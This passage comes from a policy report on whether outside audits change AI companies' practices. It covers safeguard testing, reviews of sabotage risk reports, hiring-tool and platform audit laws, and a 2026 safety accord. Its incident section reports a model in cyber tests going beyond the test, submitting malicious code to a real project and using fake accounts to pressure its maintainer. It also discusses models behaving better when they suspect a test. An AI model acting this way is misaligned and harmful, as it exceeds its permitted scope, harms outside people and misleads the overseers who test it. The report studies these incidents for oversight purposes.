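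Both governments have partly backed these accounts. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced that CAISI's work had led the companies to make "concrete security improvements", and it referred readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI also referred readers to the posts, and its judgement that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appears in OpenAI's own post. The testers were evidently content with what the companies wrote, which is better evidence than a company's word alone. But the companies chose which fixes to describe, and they had good reason to choose the successful ones.

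All of these changes were to safeguards. UK AISI kept testing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI described the work as an ongoing collaboration not tied to any single launch. Both institutes tested Anthropic's filters before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic did not report delaying either model.

It is also unclear how long the repairs last. Brundage and colleagues found that AI companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk, so a safeguard that held in August 2025 may be weaker on a later model. OpenAI could help prevent this by automatically testing every new version against the collection of jailbreaks that UK AISI discovered, which it has already used to measure its improved monitoring.

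### Reviews of a company's own safety case

Besides testing models, METR has checked the arguments companies make about them, which is closer to an audit. Early in 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage by deliberately undermining the people relying on it.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report dated 11 February, along with other private evidence. METR's full review (METR, 2026) also draws on METR's own measurements of what the model could do, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic chose to share. METR received a revised report on 3 March. It expected the public version to closely match this revision, and promised to update its review if any further change affected its opinion. METR also published an account of how its reviews of the earlier and revised reports differed.

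METR's review may well have prompted some of the revision, and readers can follow the exchange, which they could not do with the hiring-tool audits. But the revision only changed the wording of a report. Anthropic had already released the model the report described when METR published its review on 12 March, and no release depended on the outcome.

A second review shows that a company can revise its case and still not satisfy the reviewer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took later changes into account but still did not find that the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR thought a survey that Anthropic relied on was very weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people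 answer such questions unreliably. The sceptics would expect companies to correct a sentence, which takes minutes, and put off running a better survey, which could take weeks, but one case can't establish that they do.

METR needs invitations from companies like Anthropic, but it published this criticism anyway. Anthropic still went on to sign an agreement with METR for a much larger investigation.

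Brundage and colleagues list two earlier reviews of this kind. One is METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report, which they consider among the first audits at level one of their scale of assurance. The other is an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI can repair ChatGPT Agent in a day because it runs the product itself, but it can't add a safeguard to copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so a reviewer of such a model has to persuade the company before the release.

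### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could break into simulated computer networks. It had switched off their cyber safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

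The audit helped cause the behaviour it found. The Record quotes UK AISI admitting that its own "evaluation design choices" had enabled the behaviour to some degree, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Anthropic was also dealing with separate incidents at the time, which makes it harder to tell what it changed because of UK AISI.

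| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 July | UK AISI notices unusual data transfers and contains the activity within about an hour |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during another evaluator's tests |
| 4 August | UK AISI publishes a report on its own incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes the changes it has made |
| 1 October | UK AISI announces that it can resume most of its tests |
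| 23 October | Anthropic and UK AISI publish separate investigations |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several changes the company made within a month. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that alerts a person and blocks the action when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to better-isolated systems. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and part of that training had not restarted by 31 August.

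Pausing training can put a company behind its competitors, so this is some of the best evidence that outside testing can change what a company does. Anthropic also separated what it had finished from what it was still doing, which the ICO's official measure does not. But the company had strong reasons of its own to act, since its models had broken into other people's systems and it had just disclosed this publicly.

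Some of the work Anthropic described began before the July incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer of 150 product engineers to security and related work as part of the company's response. But Anthropic says that effort began in April and that most of the teams had met their goals by early summer. Counting it as a result of the July incidents would give the evaluators too much credit.

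OpenAI deserves some of the credit for what Anthropic found, because Anthropic began searching its records in July in response to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a test. This resembles Johnson's finding that publicity about one factory improved safety at others, although here the company published the news itself.

Other changes applied to the evaluators. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules, such as keeping tests off the internet by default and monitoring them as they run. These precautions are reasonable given what had happened, and Anthropic said it was following them too. They also make evaluators more dependent on the company's agreement, because an evaluator that wants to give a model internet access must first work out with Anthropic whether it can do so safely.

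OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 unsanctioned events in UK AISI's tests. The company promised to review its approach to outside testing in the following weeks, including how it decides on internet access and when a test should stop. This is closer to accepting the findings than to completing a change in practice.

UK AISI had to change as well. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It made these changes before restarting the paused tests, a stricter condition than any it could impose on Anthropic.

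### Did anyone check Anthropic's changes?

Most of the information about Anthropic's changes comes from Anthropic itself. Its agreement with METR covers the incidents at the other evaluator but not the one at UK AISI. The agreement gives METR access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for this kind of access on the ground that testing a model from outside reveals little about a company's internal systems and practices.

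METR's investigation proved useful before it had properly begun. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed and found in it a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found no others as serious. Outside scrutiny can evidently make a company examine itself more closely, and here the benefit should last longer than it did in the hospitals, because the incident is now on the record.

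Anthropic has also added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks. In a simulated version of one of the other evaluator's tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still worrying, and Anthropic doubts how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

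XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its better score reflects compliance in form only, and customers may not benefit.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such scores. The researchers reran the UK AISI scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's written reasoning treats everything around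 it as simulated.

UK AISI was well placed to check whether Anthropic's next model had the same fault, but Semafor reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the institute. This may be partly because UK AISI had not yet restarted its riskiest cyber tests.

### Why findings change safeguards more than releases

None of the changes described here involved cancelling or postponing a release. After the July incident, Anthropic paused tests and training, but at the end of August some of its partners still had access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was writing new rules for them.

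The obvious explanation is that adding safeguards is better for business than delaying a release. A better filter takes some engineers a few weeks and makes the product safer to sell, while a delay gives competitors time to catch up. Companies in other industries also tended to make the changes that benefited them. But sometimes a new safeguard is the right response. If OpenAI can repair a flaw in one business day, it doesn't need to postpone a product for a month.

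Companies also strongly influence how serious a finding looks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind paid outside testers and let them choose their methods, but its own staff then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but did not name the testers, so nobody outside xAI could ask them whether they had found a reason to delay release.

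Outsiders could also have missed a delay. A company that holds back a model for three weeks after a bad test may never announce it, especially if it had not published a release date. Anthropic's pause in training may have caused an unannounced delay like this. So the lack of announced delays is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason the 86% is.

Companies could show whether they act on outside findings by stating before each outside test what result would make them postpone the release. Naming this threshold in advance would make it much harder for a company to decide afterwards that a bad result didn't justify a delay. Companies could then report the result in the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards vary substantially in how they describe outside testing and often leave out the methods.

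## Do compulsory audits of AI do better?

Companies can refuse a consensual audit or limit what it covers, so the obvious remedy is to make audits compulsory. New York City was the first to require them for commercial AI systems, with a law on automated hiring tools. The European Union followed with yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and in 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring them for frontier AI companies.

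### New York City's bias audits

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

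The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its "impact ratio". A ratio of at least 0.8 satisfies the four-fifths rule, which many of the British toolmakers also used.

An employer whose tool does badly doesn't have to fix it or stop using it, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The law relies instead on publicity, since applicants are supposed to read the results and avoid biased employers, who would then look for fairer tools.

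Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a keen job applicant could find employers' audit results. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

This may not be mass disobedience, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software to rank candidates, but only one needs an audit if the other decides its recruiters' opinions count for more.

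Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

One company replied that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs in order to comply. This change in practice would not show up in a count of published audits.

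### Bad results that nobody has to see

An employer that commissions an audit has good reason to hide a bad result, since a low ratio could help someone suing it for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, if not most, would fail that rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not published the audit.

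The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. For one violation lasting a year, the most an employer could owe is:

365 × $1,500 = $547,500

If the chance of being fined were one in 100, the expected cost would be about $5,500, far less than the cost of a discrimination lawsuit. An employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to publish the audit.

The auditors had trouble getting data. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) reports that early drafts of the law covered the companies that make hiring tools, but the duty later moved to the employers that use them. The makers usually hold the data, so an auditor hired by an employer may have to persuade another company to cooperate. The ICO avoided this problem by going to the makers first, although they could have refused.

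Groves concluded that the law had failed to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. But some auditors said it had led their clients to adopt wider good practices they might not have adopted otherwise. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which is "always pretty awful in the pan". That comparison is fair because the law had no precedent, but later improvements would not help people who apply for jobs before they are made.

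### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, had one. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law.

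By then employers were publishing some unfavorable results, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. However, each audit contains many ratios, so one can easily be low. Readers also can't tell whether an employer did anything about a low ratio.

The larger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the missing applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had rejected them. The group's lowest possible selection rate is then:

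known selected / (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would drop to 450/1,200, or 37.5%. The ratio would then be 0.75, and the tool would fail.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share fell to 28%. The true share is probably much lower than 70%, but the published results can't rule out many hidden failures.

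Some audits met the letter of the law but gave almost no information about real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little historical data, and at least one set of results came from fake applicants with randomly generated scores. Such a test will usually make a tool look fair, regardless of how it treats real people. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer could publish an audit that contained little or none of its own.

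The yearly requirement did not guarantee lasting change either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's December 2025 report called this enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

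DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

DCWP replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, given the state of the complaint line and how rarely job applicants know enough about a tool to complain about it.

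The Comptroller made 13 recommendations to DCWP, which accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and review audits more carefully. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to investigate fully the ones the Comptroller had found. These steps were the most likely to turn up offenders. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

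Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that DCWP had more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, but also pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so his investigators will have to divide their time between hiring audits and other work.

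### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission, rather than the company, decides whether the audit requirement applies. It designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must have an audit every year. A company that disagrees with its designation has to go to court. Zalando and Amazon did, and both lost in the EU's General Court in 2025.

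The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. EY audited Facebook and Instagram in the first round and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The law forbids fees that depend on the result and stops an auditor from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a limit of three years, and its factories still found lenient auditors. EY and KPMG may be more careful than a small pollution laboratory, because their reputations are far more valuable and outsiders can read their reports. Nobody has tested this by sending independent engineers to repeat their checks.

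Under the law, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), an auditor must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. A platform that fails one duty gets the same negative overall opinion as a platform that fails 20, so the share of negative opinions is a poor guide to how platforms behave.

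The platform's reply is more useful. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, it must adopt an implementation report that describes what it will do about them. If it declines a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the problem. It must publish the audit and implementation reports, with confidential material removed, within three months of receiving the audit.

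This is a clear improvement on the ICO's hiring-tool audits, where outsiders couldn't learn which companies had accepted only part of a recommendation. A platform that refuses a recommendation has to do so publicly. The next year's auditor can also check whether the platform kept its promises, though the platform may have hired a different firm by then.

Some of the standards are vague. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or freedom of expression, but nobody has defined how much harm is too much. An auditor can easily check that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform's recommendation algorithm, which chooses what each user sees, is spreading less disinformation than a year ago. Auditors in this position tend to check the document, as Power would have predicted.

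Researchers have so far studied how the auditors work more than what happened after the audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* compares the auditors' methods in four first-round reports, for three of the law's provisions on algorithms. This comparison can show whether an audit was thorough, but not whether Facebook changed anything because of it.

The clearest changes came from the Commission's own investigations. In April 2024 it opened a case over a TikTok scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the scheme. TikTok withdrew it from the EU and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, also followed an investigation that began before the first audit reports came out. Audits may still have prompted less visible improvements, but when a platform visibly changed a product,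 it was dealing with officials who could suspend it or fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Researchers could now take every recommendation in the first round of reports, read what the platform promised, and check whether the auditors in the second and third rounds found the same fault again. This simple study would measure fairly well whether platforms carried out the recommendations. Showing that the audits caused any improvement would be harder, because the law applied to all the largest platforms and left no similar group without audits.

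### State laws on frontier AI

California's main law on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026 and does not require an audit. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. All frontier developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

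A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but if none did, it can comply by saying so. In 2024 the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits.

SB 53 does make some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in this group, that is:

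$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue

The developer also writes the framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible. A promise like "We will consider outside testing where appropriate" is very hard to violate. The American employers Edelman studied were in a similar position.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. California trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The report argues that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

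A developer might promise in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain level. An official could ask for the dated results and confirm that the test came before the release. An outside evaluator could repeat the test on a saved copy of the model, and later incident reports might reveal a danger that the test missed. But officials can check the promise only if the framework names a test and a level, which is why Singer and colleagues treat the amount of detail in frameworks as an important choice for the state. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models.

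Few people have the skills for this work, and they move between organizations. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. One of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

Other states have gone further on audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The group campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them.

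| State | Law | What it does about outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Requires disclosure of outside evaluators' role, but no audit |
| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups on standards for auditors |
| California | AB 1405 | Sets up a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have a third-party audit every year |
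| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a commission study how to license auditors |

Illinois is the only one of the three that compels an audit. Its law also covers the auditor's access, how long records must be kept and what must be published, all of which AI companies have otherwise negotiated privately with each evaluator. Like California, Illinois requires developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. An auditor who only checks a company's conduct against its own framework could give a good report to a company that had promised very little.

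California has instead started with the auditors. A register of auditors would let the state keep out incompetent firms, and perhaps dishonest ones. It could also exclude a small non-profit that understands frontier models well but can't afford the paperwork. Illinois developers will need auditors in the meantime, though shared standards for auditors are still at an early stage.

### What compulsion adds

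| | ICO hiring-tool audits | Local Law 144 | EU platform audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether there is an audit | The company | In practice, the employer | The Commission |
| Who chooses the auditor | The regulator | The employer | The platform |
| Duty to answer findings | Accept or reject, details unpublished | None | A published reply to recommendations |
| Maximum penalty under the law | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of turnover |

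New York's law makes audits compulsory, but in some ways the ICO's consensual audits were better. New York's auditors mostly produced a table of impact ratios, while the ICO's found faults that no such ratio would reveal, such as the database that kept people's details indefinitely. A legal duty to have an audit does not make the audit thorough, and auditing is still in effect voluntary for an employer that can decide the law doesn't apply to it.

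Under the European law, companies don't decide whether they are covered, so even those that would never have volunteered must undergo an audit and respond publicly to the findings. A similar rule could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer could no longer turn away an evaluator for being too demanding and then go without an audit.

A developer could still hire a more lenient auditor, because none of these laws adopts the central feature of the Gujarat experiment, in which someone other than the audited company assigned and paid the auditor. A legislature that requires only yearly audits would be copying the part of Gujarat's system that had failed, since those audits were already compulsory before the experiment.

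We don't yet know whether compulsory audits make frontier AI companies safer, because Illinois passed its law only this year. Finding out will be difficult without a comparison group. Illinois could make it easier by asking auditors to record each company's practices before the first audit, and by having a second team repeat some of the tests every year.

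## What do the current agreements with frontier AI companies provide, and what do they lack?

Illinois passed its audit law only this year, so most outside scrutiny of frontier AI companies still depends on agreements that the companies can leave. The broadest is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

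### The September 2026 accord

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as one page long and "deliberately light-touch". The accord commits each company to four steps, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team must check that these controls work and that problems are fixed. The company must also bring in an independent "external auditor or evaluator" and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

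The September text gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan lists:

| Step | Deadline | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | What the standards require |
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can delay a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Whom to hire, what they examine and when they finish |
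| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether outsiders learn what it concluded |

The dates are useful because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

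The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. The board committees are supposed to hold their first meeting by the day the standards are due. At that meeting, directors will be able to see whether the company has hired people and written documents, but they will have little evidence that the controls work.

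A more serious weakness of the accord is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. Suppose a developer sets a monitor to alert staff once a model has tried 100 times to reach a forbidden website. The auditor confirms that the alert goes off at the hundredth attempt, so the control passes, although nobody noticed the first 99. PwC's favourable reports on Facebook and the certificates that Responsible Care's auditors gave to chemical companies had much the same flaw. Auditors need to be free to report that a control works as designed but is still too weak.

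The phrase "auditor or evaluator" gives companies another easy option, which is to hire a firm to test one model's knowledge of biology but never let the firm ask who read the results or whether they affected the release.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then evaluates them. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gap she describes is real. Another commentary by an auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that proper rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting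 careful ones. Similar undercutting happened in Gujarat, where plants paid less for audits than the sampling cost.

The accord is still better than New York's hiring law in one respect, because signatories promise to fix the problems they find, while an employer in New York can publish a bad result and change nothing. But the accord doesn't make anyone outside the company responsible for checking that it keeps this promise.

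### Who would enforce it?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with anyone who used the models for harm, but that remark was about misuse, not about companies that fail to hire an auditor.

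The administration has since given some officials responsibility for the accord. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the board committees are supposed to meet. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Another of the task force's leaders is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents.

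The task force sounds fairly strict. After a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports or "inadequate corrective action". But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and on the day of the signing Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. These donations may make it harder for the administration to punish a signatory, or to look impartial if it does.

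A company that lies about keeping the accord might face a penalty from someone else. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle government claims that its privacy promises were deceptive. Eight state attorneys general are now suing OpenAI over what it told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Neely (2026) sees the case as a sign that safety claims are becoming legal claims. No court has yet tested the allegations. Even if they succeed, this kind of law punishes false statements, so a company that truthfully announced it had dropped its auditor would probably be safe.

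People disagree about whether the accord is a first step or the whole policy. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already accepting responsibility. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. For those steps, the accord can only make existing practice harder to abandon.

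### The evaluators Anthropic has hired

Anthropic's contracts show how differently a company can treat two evaluators. On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic had been seeking control over what evaluators published. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's.

According to Neely's summary of the terms, six METR staff have joined so far, with access to Anthropic's hardware, office space and internal tools. METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can insist on redactions only in categories set in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into each category, but METR's right to object should discourage the worst abuses, since readers would at least learn that METR disagreed.

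The arrangement with Accenture is less independent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic pays Accenture, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. An alarming report about a leading model could hurt that business, which could give Accenture a reason to soften its findings even without pressure from Anthropic.

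Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which is reviewing the biosecurity chapter of its risk reports, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators partly substitutes for random assignment, because if METR and Accenture examined the same model and only one found a serious fault, readers could ask why. But Anthropic still picks all the evaluators, and it could give the most critical one less work the next year.

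### Agreements with governments

The US government's evaluator, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST, its parent agency, said at the time that the agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. This kind of access let CAISI find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

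Government evaluators don't rely on AI companies for money, but they need the companies' consent, which Anthropic reportedly refused to give the UK AI Security Institute in September. The evaluators also keep many of their results private.

A US executive order added a separate, voluntary framework in June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

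The government had other ways to block a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The article considers the result a de facto licensing system. How the framework itself works is hard to judge because, as The Information reported in November, the administration was refusing to release information about it.

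The withdrawal shows that the government may be able to badly hurt a company that agrees to a voluntary review, but not that it would do so because the company had not carried out an audit recommendation. American officials, like the television regulator Ayres and Braithwaite described, lack moderate penalties. They can issue a stern warning or force a company's best models off the market, but they have announced no fine or formal notice for a signatory that misses a deadline.

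### What happened to the 2023 promises

Five of the six signatories had made promises to the White House before. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, made eight commitments under President Joe Biden. For example, they promised to have outsiders test their models and to better protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

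Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and scores ranged from 13% to 83%, with OpenAI the highest. Companies did especially badly on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores are old, and some of the companies have changed a great deal since. Like the Belfer Center's count of responses to findings, they also leave out anything companies did without announcing it. The 17% is therefore a better measure of how much companies let outsiders check than of how well they protected their weights, which it probably understates.

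The gap between scores of 13% and 83% is still a warning about the accord, because all 16 companies had accepted the same commitments. A customer who knew only that a company had accepted them would have learned very little about it. Somebody should keep a similar score for the accord, which would be easier this time because some of the promises have dates. The Future of Life Institute could do so through its *AI Safety Index* survey, by asking for each auditor's name, the date of the auditor's first report and the number of findings still open.

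### How much assurance does an audit give?

A score like this would be misleading if a two-week model test counted the same as a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such audits. A level one audit examines particular systems for a limited time and relies a good deal on what the company provides. At level two, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at how the whole organisation works. The upper levels are for cases where the auditor can't assume the company is honest. Level four is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

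Suppose a company says it never trains its models on the written reasoning that its safety monitors read. At level one, an auditor might read the policy and interview the training team. At level two, it might also inspect the training code and choose for itself which runs to examine. At level four, it would need a way to detect a training run that the company had hidden.

Current practice has reached about level one at best, and METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report is among the first examples. Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to aim for level two soon, while the upper levels need methods that don't yet exist. METR's new access at Anthropic looks closer to level two, judging by the announced terms, though what METR gets to examine will be better evidence. The accord doesn't set a level, so a signatory that hired a firm for a brief test in December would meet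 the same deadline as one that let METR work inside the company.

### The agreements compared with the evidence

The table compares the four arrangements on the features that seem to make audits effective. "Unknown" means the answer isn't clear from the public descriptions.

| Feature | September accord | Anthropic and METR | Government testing | June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
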